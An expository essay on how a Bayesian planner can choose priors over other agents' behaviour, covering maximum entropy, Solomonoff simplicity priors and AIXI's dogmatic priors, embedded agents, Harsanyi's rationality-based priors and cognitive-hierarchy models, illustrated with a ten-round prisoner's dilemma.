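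The difference can lower Ann's payoff for many rounds. In Ann and Bob's game, up is Ann's best response while she thinks Bob will go left with probability above one quarter. Suppose they play repeatedly and Bob always goes right. With two pseudo-counts, Ann prefers down after three rounds. With 100, she needs 101 rounds, and in nearly all of them she gets 0 when she could have had 1. Both priors are indifferent between left and right, but they differ in how firmly Ann believes that Bob goes left about half the time. Indifference between the actions doesn't determine how firm that belief should be.

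A planner can allow for partners that respond to its actions by keeping separate counts for separate situations. *A General Framework for Interacting Bayes-Optimally with Self-Interested Agents* (2013) lets the other agent's action probabilities depend on the current state and the last d interactions. Grim trigger needs only d = 1, because it cooperates after a round in which both players cooperated and defects after any other. But with two actions each there are 4^d recent histories, or 64 for d = 3, and a planner with an independent Dirichlet prior for each has to learn every one from scratch. To avoid this slow learning, the framework accepts any parametric model and any prior, so that evidence from one situation can carry over to another, but it relies on a domain expert to supply the prior.

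### Maximum entropy

Indifference gives no guidance to an agent that knows something, but not enough to fix the probabilities. Jaynes proposed a generalisation in 1957. The Shannon entropy of a distribution p is

S(p) = −Σ p(a) ln p(a)

The entropy of a probability distribution is highest when all outcomes are equally likely and zero when one outcome is certain. Under the principle of maximum entropy, the agent chooses the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit what it knows. If it knows nothing, that distribution gives every outcome equal weight.

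The physicist David Wolpert, in *Information Theory*, applied the principle to players who are not fully rational. Suppose the planner knows the expected payoff u(a) that the other agent gets from each action, and also knows the agent's average payoff ū, but not how often it takes each action. The planner then maximises S(p) subject to two constraints, that the probabilities add up to 1 and that Σ p(a) u(a) = ū. With a multiplier μ for the first constraint and λ for the second, setting the derivative with respect to p(a) to zero gives

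−ln p(a) − 1 + μ + λu(a) = 0

and therefore

p(a) = exp(λu(a)) ÷ Σ over all actions a′ of exp(λu(a′))

Economists call this the logit rule, and physicists call it the Boltzmann distribution. The value of λ is the one that makes the average equal ū. At λ = 0 the agent plays at random, as in the no-information model, and as λ grows the probability that it takes its best action approaches 1. A negative λ would describe an agent that tends to harm itself.

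Suppose three actions give the other agent payoffs of 0, 1 and 3, and its average payoff is 2. It might take the best action two thirds of the time and the worst one third, or it might mix all three. The maximum-entropy distribution has probabilities of about 0.17, 0.25 and 0.58, with λ at about 0.42. With only two actions, the average payoff is enough to determine the probabilities.

A planner that meets a stranger rarely knows the stranger's average payoff, so someone still has to choose a prior, in practice by choosing the single number λ. The payoffs u(a) also depend on what everyone else does, so Wolpert requires every player's strategy to satisfy the logit rule given the others' strategies. He shows that a solution always exists and that solutions become Nash equilibria as λ goes to infinity.

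Wolpert's *A Predictive Theory of Games* puts a probability distribution over strategy profiles, each of which lists every player's action probabilities. The distribution is built on an entropic prior, which favours profiles with higher entropy. Unlike an equilibrium theory, which gives zero probability to every profile outside a small set, the distribution typically gives some probability to profiles in which players make mistakes. The logit solution approximates the most probable profile, though the approximation may be poor in games with few players.

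Wolpert's distribution describes the beliefs of a scientist watching the game from outside. The scientist's best single prediction depends on the penalty for being wrong, so two scientists with the same beliefs may predict different outcomes. A planner inside the game doesn't need a single prediction, because its own payoffs determine how bad each error is and it can average them over the whole distribution. But averaging over equilibria can produce a forecast in which a player doesn't best respond, even though she does in each equilibrium. Suppose the scientist gives each of Ann and Bob's two equilibria a probability of one half. The forecast then has Bob going left half the time and Ann playing down half the time, but if Bob goes left half the time, Ann's best response is to play up every time.

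Maximum entropy shares the main defect of indifference, which is that the probabilities depend on how the agent lists the possibilities. The distribution with the highest entropy gives grim trigger a probability of 1/21 over the list of 21 models, but 1/2 over the two behaviours. For continuous quantities, Wolpert's formula for entropy includes a base measure, which specifies what counts as evenly spread, and the agent has to choose that too.

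### Reference priors, and what is at stake

Statisticians have looked for priors that do not depend on how someone describes the problem. Jaynes argued in 1968 that an ignorant agent should hold the same prior after restating its problem in any equivalent form. Bernardo's reference priors, from 1979, maximise the information the agent expects to gain from a very long run of data. For an unknown probability of cooperating, Jaynes's argument leads to zero pseudo-counts for each action, Bernardo's to half a pseudo-count, and a flat prior has one. After a single cooperative move, the predicted chance of another is therefore 1, 3/4 or 2/3, respectively. Albrecht and colleagues note that people have long debated what complete uncertainty means and whether a prior can express it.

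Bernardo's criterion does handle the 20 defectors. No data could tell them apart, so splitting probability among them adds nothing to what the agent can expect to learn, and the criterion gives grim trigger 1/2 however many copies of the defector there are. In a game, however, the data depend on what the planner does. If tit for tat is added to the list, a planner that intends always to cooperate will never distinguish it from grim trigger, so the criterion gives the two of them 1/2 between them. A planner that intends to defect once and then cooperate can identify all three partners, so each gets 1/3. The planner would therefore need to know its plan before choosing the prior it is supposed to use to derive that plan.

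A different objection is that none of these priors depends on what the planner stands to lose. *Computational Rationalization* (2013), which predicts play in games where the players' payoffs are unknown, proves that the maximum-entropy prediction has the smallest worst-case log-loss among those that fit its rationality constraints. Log-loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. It is a reasonable way to score forecasts, but a planner is trying to earn points. If the partner plays grim trigger, priors that give that strategy a probability of 0.5, 0.06 and 0.04 have log-losses of 1, 4.1 and 4.6 bits. The first two priors both lead to 32 points despite the large difference in log-loss, while the third leads to only 14, although its log-loss is just slightly higher than the second's.

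The usual reply is that stakes belong in the payoffs. The threshold of 1/19 already reflects the loss from provoking a grim trigger player, so a planner that also raised the probability of grim trigger for that reason would count the loss twice. This reply is much more convincing when the probabilities rest on evidence than when they depend on how many defectors a designer happened to write down. In the latter case, the planner gives up 18 points in one case to save one in the other because of an accidental count. Albrecht and colleagues design most of their priors for payoff rather than to express ignorance.

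### Letting the data set the size of the model

Panella and Gmytrasiewicz (2016), in *Bayesian Learning of Other Agents' Finite Controllers for Interactive POMDPs*, model the other agent as a finite-state controller that chooses actions at random, with probabilities that depend on its current state. Their prior covers controllers of every finite size, so they don't have to list the possible models. The prior is nonparametric, which means the number of parameters can grow with the data.

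*Interactive POMDPs with finite-state models of other agents* (Panella and Gmytrasiewicz, 2017) gives a procedure for drawing a controller from this prior. The procedure starts with one state and chooses which state follows each combination of an action and an observation. An existing state has a weight equal to the number of transitions that already lead to it, and a new state has a weight α. The procedure continues until every state has all its transitions. States with many incoming transitions are more likely to gain others, so the controller tends to have a few states that it visits often. Each state's action probabilities come from a Dirichlet prior.

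A partner in the prisoner's dilemma has two actions and two observations, so each state has four transitions. The controller has a single state if all four lead back to it, which has probability

1/(1 + α) × 2/(2 + α) × 3/(3 + α) × 4/(4 + α)

The probability of a one-state controller is 20% when α is 1 and 0.8% when α is 5. Such a controller cannot respond to the planner, so α largely determines how much probability the planner gives to a partner that reacts. Panella and Gmytrasiewicz put a prior on α too and learn α along with the controller.

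They tested the method on the tiger game and two pursuit problems, in which the other agent's true controllers had 5, 42 and 36 states. When the learner could see everything the other agent did and observed, it settled on 5 states in the tiger game after about 64 steps. In the 42-state problem, the learned controllers had too few states even when they predicted behaviour almost perfectly, because the other agent spent less than 1% of its time in more than half of its states. The 2016 experiments also tested learning from noisy observations alone. Planning with the learned controllers always earned more reward than planning with the no-information model or the other agent's long-run action frequencies. In the 42-state problem, 256 observations closed about 90% of the reward gap between using the no-information model and knowing the true controller.

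This is good evidence that a planner with a flexible prior can learn to predict another agent, but the setting was easy. The other agent did not respond to the planner's actions, and the planner finished learning before it began to act, so it could not provoke anyone while its model was still poor. In the 2017 paper, the planner learns while it acts, and its rewards still improve. In one example, two such planners learn about each other and come to coordinate. A ten-round game against a grim trigger player is too short for this kind of learning. The planner has to make its first move before it has any data to set the size of the model, so its first prediction depends entirely on the priors for α and for the action probabilities.

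## Priors that favour simple models

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi left the choice of prior open and named only one candidate, Kolmogorov complexity. It fits their framework because they require the other agent's rule for choosing actions to be computable, so some program can carry it out. A planner that gives shorter programs more probability can make a definite prediction before it has any data.

### Program length as a prior

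The Kolmogorov complexity of a model, K(m), is the length in bits of the shortest program that carries out the model on a chosen reference machine. The reference machine is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and choosing one is like choosing a programming language. Ray Solomonoff introduced the corresponding prior in 1964. It gives each model a weight of about

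w(m) = 2^(−K(m))

Each extra bit in a model's program halves the model's prior weight, which is roughly the chance of producing the model by tossing a coin for every bit of a program. Every computable model gets some weight, and the weights add up to at most one as long as no valid program is the beginning of another.

Suppose, for example, that a binary code describes finite-state controllers with one or two states. Each description starts with 0 for one state or 10 for two, followed by one bit for the action in each state. A two-state controller needs four more bits to give the next state for each combination of current state and planner's move. The unconditional defector therefore takes 2 bits and grim trigger takes 8.

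Twenty of the two-state controllers also defect in every round. With equal weights, 20 redundant defectors were enough to change the planner's first move. Under this prior, each has only 1/64 of the one-state defector's weight, so together they raise the total weight on constant defection by 31% instead of multiplying it by 21.

### Two related penalties for complexity

Minimum description length is a statistical method that chooses the model with the smallest value of

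K(m) + log₂(1 / P(data | m))

The first term, K(m), is the length of the model, and the second is the length of the data when encoded using the model. The model that minimises their sum also maximises 2^(−K(m)) × P(data | m), so it has the highest posterior probability under the Solomonoff prior. In practice, statisticians replace K(m) with the model's length in some code they can compute.

A planner should, however, average over models instead of using only the most probable one. If grim trigger is one bit longer than the defector, it has a probability of 1/3. Minimum description length selects the defector before round one, so a planner that uses only the selected model defects. A planner that averages over both models cooperates, because 1/3 is far above the threshold of 1/19.

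Bayesian model selection penalises complexity even when the models start with equal probabilities. Suppose that under one model the partner always defects, and under another it cooperates with a fixed but unknown probability, with a flat prior over that probability. After ten defections, the first model assigns the data probability 1 and the second assigns it 1/11. The second model does worse because it is more flexible and spreads its probability over many sequences that didn't occur. This penalty comes entirely from the data, so it can't help the planner with its first move, whereas the Solomonoff prior penalises longer programs from the start.

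### What the prior guarantees

A planner with a Solomonoff prior predicts by averaging over all computable models. It therefore gives any sequence of events at least w(m) times the probability that the partner's true model m gives it. Taking logarithms shows that the planner's total log-loss exceeds that of the true model by at most K(m) bits, however long the game lasts.

For example, suppose the partner is deterministic and has a 30-bit program. Whenever the planner gives the partner's actual move a probability of 1/2 or less, it uses up at least one of the 30 bits. This can happen at most 30 times, even in an endless game, but in a ten-round game it could happen in every round. As Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, the guarantee doesn't help when the shortest program has more bits than the agent has steps.

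No computer can calculate the prior exactly. To find K(m), it would have to check whether any shorter program also produces m, but some programs run forever and no general procedure can identify all of them. A computer can instead run every program in parallel and add each one's weight when its output appears. The estimate rises towards the true value, but nobody can tell how close it is.

Acting on the prior is even harder. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under a Solomonoff prior over all computable environments. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proved that no procedure eventually settles on AIXI's exact choices, even if it can revise its answers forever, though some procedures do settle on choices as close to optimal as desired.

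### Four bits or five

In the ten-round game, suppose the shortest program for grim trigger is k bits longer than the one for the defector. If these are the only two candidates, the probability of grim trigger is

p = 1/(1 + 2^k)

The planner cooperates first if p is above 1/19, that is, if 2^k is below 18. When k is four bits, p is 1/17, and cooperating first is worth 10.35 points compared with 10.24 for defecting. When k is five bits, p is 1/33, and the planner defects because cooperating first is worth only 9.70 points compared with 10.12 for defecting. The controller code above makes grim trigger six bits longer, so a planner that uses that code also defects.

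In a game of T rounds, the planner cooperates if k is below log₂(2T − 2). In a hundred-round game, it still cooperates when the difference is seven bits, and each doubling of the game's length raises the limit by about one bit.

The six-bit difference reflects a wider pattern, because a partner that reacts to the planner usually needs a longer program than one that ignores it. A simplicity prior therefore tends to favour partners that the planner can't influence, but a bad opening does lasting damage only with partners that react.

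### The choice of reference machine

Program lengths depend on the reference machine, but only up to a constant. If a program runs on machine V, it also runs on machine U after someone adds an interpreter for V written for U. The interpreter has the same length whatever the program, so for any two machines there is a constant c such that, for every model m,

|K_U(m) − K_V(m)| ≤ c

This result, the invariance theorem, means that changing the machine adds at most c bits to the upper bound on the planner's total log-loss. In an endless game, the average extra loss per round shrinks towards zero, so the choice of machine hardly matters for long-run prediction.

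The choice of description language can easily change the planner's first move. Suppose the designer changes the controller code so that the single bit 1 stands for grim trigger, and puts a 0 in front of every old description. Grim trigger now takes one bit and the defector takes three. The probability of grim trigger rises from 1/65 to 4/5, and the planner cooperates. A language designed for writing game strategies might well have a short command for "has the other player ever defected?", so the new code is less contrived than it looks.

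An interpreter for an ordinary programming language takes many thousands of bits, but a difference of one bit is enough to change the plan in the ten-round game. Even if the constant in the invariance theorem were only 20 bits, a 20-bit handicap for grim trigger would still matter in a game of half a million rounds. The theorem therefore gives the planner almost no guidance on its first move.

### Dogmatic priors

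An unlucky choice of machine can do much more damage than this. Leike and Hutter proved that, for almost any policy, some Solomonoff-style prior makes AIXI follow that policy and never try anything else. They call such a prior dogmatic.

Leike and Hutter build the dogmatic prior from any computable policy π and any universal prior ξ, meaning one that gives positive weight to every computable environment. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy is a weighted average of its rewards. They define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. The dogmatic prior mixes ν and ξ in the proportion 1 to ε, for a small positive ε.

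ν and ξ predict the same observations as long as the agent follows π, so Bayes' rule never changes their relative weights. If ε is 0.01, the agent always gives ν a probability of about 99%. A deviation is worth nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its expected value is at most 0.01/1.01. The agent therefore keeps to π as long as it expects π to earn more than 0.01, and so never finds out whether the punishment is real.

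For example, suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets every third bit right. An agent with a dogmatic prior for π earns an average of 1/3, although it could earn 1/2 by guessing at random. The dogmatic prior still gives positive probability to every computable environment, including the true one. The agent learns to predict accurately what happens under its own policy, but not what would happen under a better one.

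The threat is milder in a prisoner's dilemma with known payoffs, because a planner that defects gets at least 1 point per round. But a prior can have a similar effect without being rigged. For example, Poland and Hutter's planner never learned to cooperate with partners that required three cooperative moves first.

These results undermine the main claims that AIXI is optimal. One claim was that AIXI has the highest possible Legg-Hutter intelligence, the expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. Leike and Hutter proved that an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum under a different universal prior. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum under some universal prior.

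AIXI is Pareto optimal, as had been claimed, but Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Whenever two policies choose different actions after some history, some computable environment rewards the first policy's choice forever and never rewards the second's, so neither policy can dominate the other.

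Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural choices, but there is no accepted definition of a natural machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but found that the stationary distribution he was looking for doesn't exist.

Another idea is to accept only machines that can simulate a standard machine, and be simulated by it, using short interpreters. This can still admit dogmatic machines. When ε is 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only seven extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. The interpreter that lets the standard machine simulate the dogmatic one has to describe the policy π, so it is longer for a complicated dogma than for a simple one such as "always defect". This approach also still requires choosing a standard machine.

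Leike and Hutter note that extra exploration can overcome a dogmatic prior, but the agent must then take actions that it expects to greatly reduce its reward.

### When the agent is part of its own hypothesis

So far, the planner has had beliefs about its partner but not about itself. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study embedded Bayesian agents, which are uncertain about both. Each of the agent's hypotheses is a "universe", which specifies its own policy and its environment, including any other agents. The agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, and updates its beliefs on both. For each possible action, it works out what result it would expect if it learned that it had taken that action, and it picks the action with the best expected result.

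An embedded agent can learn about its partner from its own move if its prior makes the two agents' policies correlated, whereas an ordinary planner learns nothing about its partner this way. A simplicity prior creates this correlation because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. If both agents run the same program, the description needs to include it only once.

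Meulemans and colleagues proved that the Solomonoff prior has such correlations on every reference machine, and that the correlations are arbitrarily strong for some pairs of policy and environment. They used reflective oracles and a related construction of their own, both hypothetical devices, to let embedded agents predict one another without an endless regress.

The effect on behaviour is clearest in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Let s be the probability the agent assigns to its partner being an exact copy of itself. If the partner is not a copy, its policy is drawn independently from the same prior as the agent's own. Let q be the probability that a policy drawn from this prior cooperates.

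If the agent cooperates, a copy certainly cooperates too, and an independent partner does so with probability q. The overall chance that the partner cooperates is s + (1 − s)q. If the agent defects, a copy certainly defects, so the chance is only (1 − s)q. With the usual payoffs, the expected values are

cooperate: 3 × (s + (1 − s)q)

defect: 1 + 4 × (1 − s)q

The agent should therefore cooperate if s is above (1 + q)/(3 + q). When q is 1/2, this threshold is 3/7, or about 43%.

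| Probability of a copy (s) | Chance partner cooperates if agent cooperates | Chance partner cooperates if agent defects | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 2.00 | 2.33 |
| 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

The top row is the ordinary case of independent beliefs, in which defecting is always better. In the bottom row, the agent is certain that it faces a copy, so it compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection and cooperates. In a ten-round game, two such agents would cooperate even in the last round and score 30 points each. Each would expect its partner to make the same move as it does, so it would expect a total of only 28 points if it defected in the last round.

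### How likely is a copy?

Meulemans and colleagues argue that simplicity favours a high value of s, because a universe with two identical agents has roughly half the description length of one with two different agents of similar complexity. For example, if a policy takes 20 bits to describe, a universe with two copies of it takes a little over 20 bits, and one with two different 20-bit policies takes about 40. This is a good argument for preferring a copy to any particular alternative.

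But s depends on the weight of the copy relative to that of all the many alternatives together. If the weights of all possible partner programs add up to 1, the length of the agent's own program cancels out, and s depends only on the length of the instruction "use the same program again" compared with that of "read another program". If the two instructions are equally long, s is 1/2 and the agent in the table cooperates. If the first is one bit longer, s is 1/3 and the agent defects. The correlation exists on every machine, but the machine again determines whether it is strong enough for the agent to cooperate on the first move.

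Evidence can make up for a weak prior. Meulemans and colleagues consider two identical agents that play repeatedly and care only about the current round. The payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, so an agent cooperates only when it thinks its partner is more likely than not to be a copy of itself. The agents always make the same move, and each matching move is evidence that they are copies.

Suppose s starts at 0.2. The agents defect at first, while each tracks the probability that a randomly drawn policy would have defected in every round so far. Once this probability falls below 1/4, they switch to cooperation permanently. If the prior gives too much weight to policies that always defect, the probability never falls that far, and the agents defect forever.

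### The causal objection

Meulemans and colleagues base their agents on evidential decision theory, in which an agent chooses the action that would be the best evidence of a good outcome. Under causal decision theory, the agent considers only what its action would cause. A causal decision theorist objects that cooperating may be good evidence that a copy of the agent is cooperating too, but doesn't cause it to. On this view, defecting earns more whatever the partner does, because the agent's move has no effect on its partner's.

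A causal agent updates its beliefs on its observations but not on its own action, so it assigns the same probability to its partner cooperating whichever move it is considering. In the table, that probability would be 1/2 in every row, so the agent would defect even if it were certain it faced a copy.

Meulemans and colleagues reply that causal decision theory is correct for an agent that is separate from the system it models. But an embedded agent's deliberation is part of the universe. If the agent treats its deliberation as an intervention from outside, it ignores evidence about similar agents and makes worse predictions. It also does worse in the game, where two causal copies get 1 point each and two embedded copies that recognise each other get 3 each.

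The reply is convincing about prediction, because the moves of two exact copies match and a forecaster who ignores this will make avoidable mistakes. The comparison of payoffs is less likely to persuade a causal decision theorist, who can answer that either cooperator would have got 5 points by defecting alone. The two sides disagree about whether one of two identical programs can really defect alone, and a theorem about priors can't settle that.

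Meulemans and colleagues describe an ordinary planner that also cooperates, but because of a false belief. Its prior includes an environment that copies its current move, and after enough matching moves it comes to believe that its choice causes its partner's. They argue that simplicity gives much less reason to take such an environment seriously than to expect a second copy of the same agent.

Correlated beliefs can also make dogmatic priors worse. An embedded agent may treat its own departure from a policy as evidence that its universe has low rewards, and so never depart from that policy. Meulemans and colleagues proved that when agents must learn their rewards as well as one another's behaviour, any set of deterministic policies can be best responses to beliefs that the agents' observations never contradict.

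## Priors that assume the other agent reasons

A simplicity prior ignores what the other agent wants, so it gives a policy that loses points for that agent the same weight as an equally short policy that wins points. But the planner often knows the other agent's payoffs, and an agent that can reason will act on them. In 1982, *Management Science* published an exchange about how much this knowledge should shape the prior.

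### Kadane and Larkey against Harsanyi

Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, asked how game theory changes if a probability is a person's degree of belief. On their view, a player assigns a probability to each action the opponent might take, then chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. The player does not need a solution concept, a rule such as Nash equilibrium for picking out the results of rational play. Whether the opponent is rational is a question of fact. Levi (1998), in *Prediction, bayesian deliberation and correlated equilibrium*, recalls their point that rational players can assign these probabilities and maximize expected payoff without reaching a Nash equilibrium.

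This leaves open where the probabilities come from. Larrouy and Lecouteux (2017), in *Mindreading and Endogenous Beliefs in Games*, report that Kadane and Larkey thought economists should investigate that question and suggested looking to cognitive psychology.

Harsanyi replied in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982). He argued that rejecting solution concepts throws away the important information that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. He saw game theory's task as finding a rational way to choose the subjective probabilities. He added that solution concepts can help players form reasonable expectations even when they do not expect complete rationality.

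Kadane and Larkey's approach still lets a player use evidence that the opponent is rational. The disagreement is over whether to assume rationality as a premise of the problem or treat it as a hypothesis with its own probability.

The game theorist Robert Aumann later made a similar criticism of Kadane and Larkey. He proposed a prior that assumes everyone is rational, believes that everyone else is, and so on, and that all players start from the same prior. Larrouy and Lecouteux object that theorists who make these assumptions are working backwards, finding an equilibrium and then constructing beliefs that would justify it. In *Bayesian Game Theorists and Non-Bayesian Players*, Lecouteux calls the resulting priors a mathematical artefact. A planner has to choose before there is any play to work backwards from, so such a prior doesn't help it decide what to do.

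### Both views in the ten-round game

If rationality is common knowledge in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, both players are rational, both know it, both know that they know it, and so on. A rational partner defects in round ten because no later round depends on its choice. If it knows that the planner is rational too, it expects the planner to defect in round ten whatever happens, so it gains nothing by cooperating in round nine. Each further layer of knowledge rules out cooperation one round earlier, and the tenth layer rules it out in round one.

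The planner's prior then puts all its weight on defection. Even the first layer excludes grim trigger, because a grim trigger player whose partner has never defected cooperates in round ten, when defecting would score more. The planner therefore defects in every round, scoring 10 points if its partner is as rational as it assumed and 14 if the partner plays grim trigger.

Kadane and Larkey's view allows the planner to give grim trigger any probability its evidence supports. Suppose two planners meet, and each gives its partner a probability of 1/2 of playing grim trigger and 1/2 of always defecting. Both cooperate in round one, so each concludes that its partner is playing grim trigger. They keep cooperating until round ten, when both defect. Each scores 28 points, compared with 10 under common knowledge of rationality.

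Both planners were wrong about their partner, and either could have scored 30 by defecting from round nine. This supports Harsanyi's complaint that the planners ignored useful information. But if both had known everything he wanted them to know, both would have lost 18 points.

A planner can also treat common knowledge of rationality as one hypothesis among several. Suppose it gives this hypothesis probability r and splits the rest evenly between grim trigger and the defector. Grim trigger then has probability (1 − r)/2, so the planner still cooperates first if r is below 17/19, or about 89%. Harsanyi's information therefore changes the plan only if the planner is more confident of it than that.

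In other games, the same information rules out no actions. The standard way to find which actions common knowledge of rationality allows is to delete every action that is not a best response to any belief about the others, then repeat with the actions that remain (van Damme, 2002, *Strategic Equilibrium*). In Ann and Bob's game, every action survives. Ann knows that Bob is rational, but she still has no reason to prefer one probability of his going left to another.

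### Deriving the prior from the game

Harsanyi and the economist Reinhard Selten tried to fill this gap in a 1988 book on choosing among equilibria. The stag hunt shows how their method works. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. If both hunt stag, each gets 4, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0. A hunter who chooses hare gets 3 whatever the other does. The game has two Nash equilibria in which each hunter makes a definite choice: both hunt stag, or both hunt hare. If the other hunter chooses stag with probability p, hunting stag has an expected payoff of 4p, so it is better than hunting hare only when p is above 3/4.

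Harsanyi and Selten derive a starting value of p from the payoffs. Each hunter supposes that the other expects stag with some probability z and will hunt stag if z is above 3/4. The hunter does not know z, so he treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A quarter of these values are above 3/4, so the starting prior gives stag a probability of 1/4. Hunting stag then has an expected payoff of 1 and hunting hare has a payoff of 3, so both hunt hare.

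In this game, the hunters' plans already form an equilibrium. When they do not, the tracing procedure adjusts them gradually. It replaces each player's payoff with a mixture

t × (payoff against the other's current plan) + (1 − t) × (payoff against the starting prior)

and follows the equilibrium of this modified game as t rises from 0 to 1. At t = 0, each player responds only to the prior. At t = 1, each responds only to what the other actually plans, so the procedure ends at an equilibrium of the original game.

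For example, suppose Ann starts out 90% sure that Bob will hunt stag, while Bob thinks there is only a 50% chance that Ann will. At t = 0, Ann plans to hunt stag and Bob plans to hunt hare. As t rises, Bob's plan counts for more in Ann's calculation, and her value for stag, 3.6 × (1 − t), falls to 3 when t reaches 1/6. Bob's value for stag rises, but it would not reach 3 until t = 1/2, so Ann switches first and both end up hunting hare. If Bob had started out 72% sure that Ann would hunt stag, he would have switched at t = 0.107, before Ann, and both would have hunted stag.

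The tracing procedure has some independent support. Hendon, Jacobsen and colleagues studied generalised fictitious play in two-player games where each player has two actions. As players give more weight to their initial prior, the equilibrium they eventually learn to play becomes almost always the one that tracing selects.

But the tracing procedure always ends at an equilibrium, so it can lead a planner to disregard good evidence. In every Nash equilibrium of the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, both players defect in every round. A planner that starts out 90% sure that the other player uses grim trigger would therefore still finish the procedure expecting defection. Kadane and Larkey's planner would best-respond to its 90% prior and cooperate.

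The starting prior is also questionable. It comes from applying the principle of indifference to the other hunter's beliefs instead of their actions, much like the even spread in the tiger game. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, regard this as somewhat ad hoc. In their method, each hunter observes the value of a hare with a small error and does not know exactly what the others observed. A hunter who sees a very high value hunts hare whatever the others do, which makes hare the best choice at slightly lower values too, and so on down to a threshold. A similar argument works upwards from very low values.

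The two methods agree when there are two hunters but can lead to opposite choices when there are more. Suppose three hunters must all take part to catch the stag, which still pays 4 each, and a hare is worth 1.4. Under Harsanyi and Selten's method, each hunter expects each of the others to hunt stag with probability 0.65. The chance that both do is 0.4225, so hunting stag is worth an expected 1.69, and everyone hunts stag. Under van Damme and Carlsson's method, the hunters choose stag only if a hare is worth less than 4/3 (about 1.33), so everyone hunts hare.

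Harsanyi and Selten's full theory also settles the two-player stag hunt without tracing, by giving priority to an equilibrium that all the players prefer, which in this game is stag. Van Damme finds their arguments for this priority unconvincing, and notes that Harsanyi proposed in 1995 to stop comparing equilibria by their payoffs. So theorists have not agreed on a prior derived from payoffs and rationality alone, even for a game with two players and two actions.

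### Reasoning that stops after a few steps

Another approach is to assume that the partner reasons, but only to a limited depth. In one guessing game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The average cannot be above 100, so nobody should guess more than 67. If nobody does, nobody should guess more than 45, and so on down to zero, the only equilibrium. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, report that the average in experiments is usually between 20 and 35, so a player who guesses zero in the first round will usually lose. The average moves close to zero when the same group plays repeatedly.

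Level-k models explain such results by assuming that players differ in how many steps they reason. A level-0 player does not think about the others and, in most versions, chooses at random. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on. In the guessing game, level-0 players guess 50 on average, so level 1 guesses 33.3 and level 2 guesses 22.2.

A level-2 player in this model believes that everyone else is at level 1, which is never quite true. In the cognitive hierarchy of Camerer and colleagues, players allow for all the levels below their own. The share of players at level k follows a Poisson distribution with mean τ:

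f(k) = e^(−τ) × τ^k ÷ k!

A level-k player believes that the share of players at each lower level h is

g_k(h) = f(h) ÷ (f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1))

Players know the relative sizes of the groups that reason fewer steps than they do, but each wrongly believes that nobody else reasons as far. Camerer and colleagues chose the Poisson form because each further step of reasoning strains working memory, so the share of players who take it should shrink. When they estimated the shares for levels 0 to 7 separately, the fit improved by less than 1% in four of the five data sets.

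With τ = 1.5, a level-2 player thinks that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. The expected average is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, so the player guesses 26.7.

| Level | Share of players | Guess, plain level-k | Guess, cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |

Across 24 data sets from the guessing game, the median estimate of τ was 1.61. Values between 1 and 2 fit the results of nearly 100 games of various kinds, and Camerer and colleagues suggest using 1.5 for games where τ hasn't been estimated. A planner whose prior is the distribution with τ = 1.5 would expect an average of about 33.5 in a large group, and should guess about 22.

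This is the kind of psychological prior that Kadane and Larkey asked for. It also keeps part of what Harsanyi wanted, since every player above level 0 best-responds to a belief about the others. But the prior depends heavily on what it assumes about level 0, as the ten-round game shows.

Suppose level-0 players choose at random in every round, as in the no-information model. A level-1 player then always defects. Level-2 players face a mixture of random players and defectors, none of whom react to others' moves, so they always defect too, and so does every higher level. The planner should therefore defect, as it would under common knowledge of rationality.

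Suppose instead that level-0 players play grim trigger, and that players at every other level also stop cooperating for good once their partner defects. A level-1 player cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth. In the plain level-k model, each higher level starts defecting one round earlier, until level 10 defects from the start. In the cognitive hierarchy with τ = 1.5, players at level 2 and above all start defecting in round nine. They believe that more than half of the others are at levels 0 and 1 and will still cooperate in round nine, so defecting in round eight would lose them more than it gained. The planner's best plan is also to cooperate for eight rounds.

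Camerer and colleagues describe random play at level 0 as a placeholder assumption that later research could relax. It is often good enough in one-round games, but in a repeated game it implies that level-0 agents don't react to what the planner does.

### Language models as level-k players

A planner's partners may also be language models, and researchers have begun to measure how many steps of reasoning these models take. In *CHBench*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) had six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, play 15 games against one another for 30 rounds each, and fitted cognitive hierarchies to their choices. Without a record of earlier rounds, the models' mean levels ranged from 0.44 to 1.25, below the 1.5 that Camerer and colleagues suggest for people. With a full record, they ranged from 1.07 to 1.32. Each model's level changed little across opponents.

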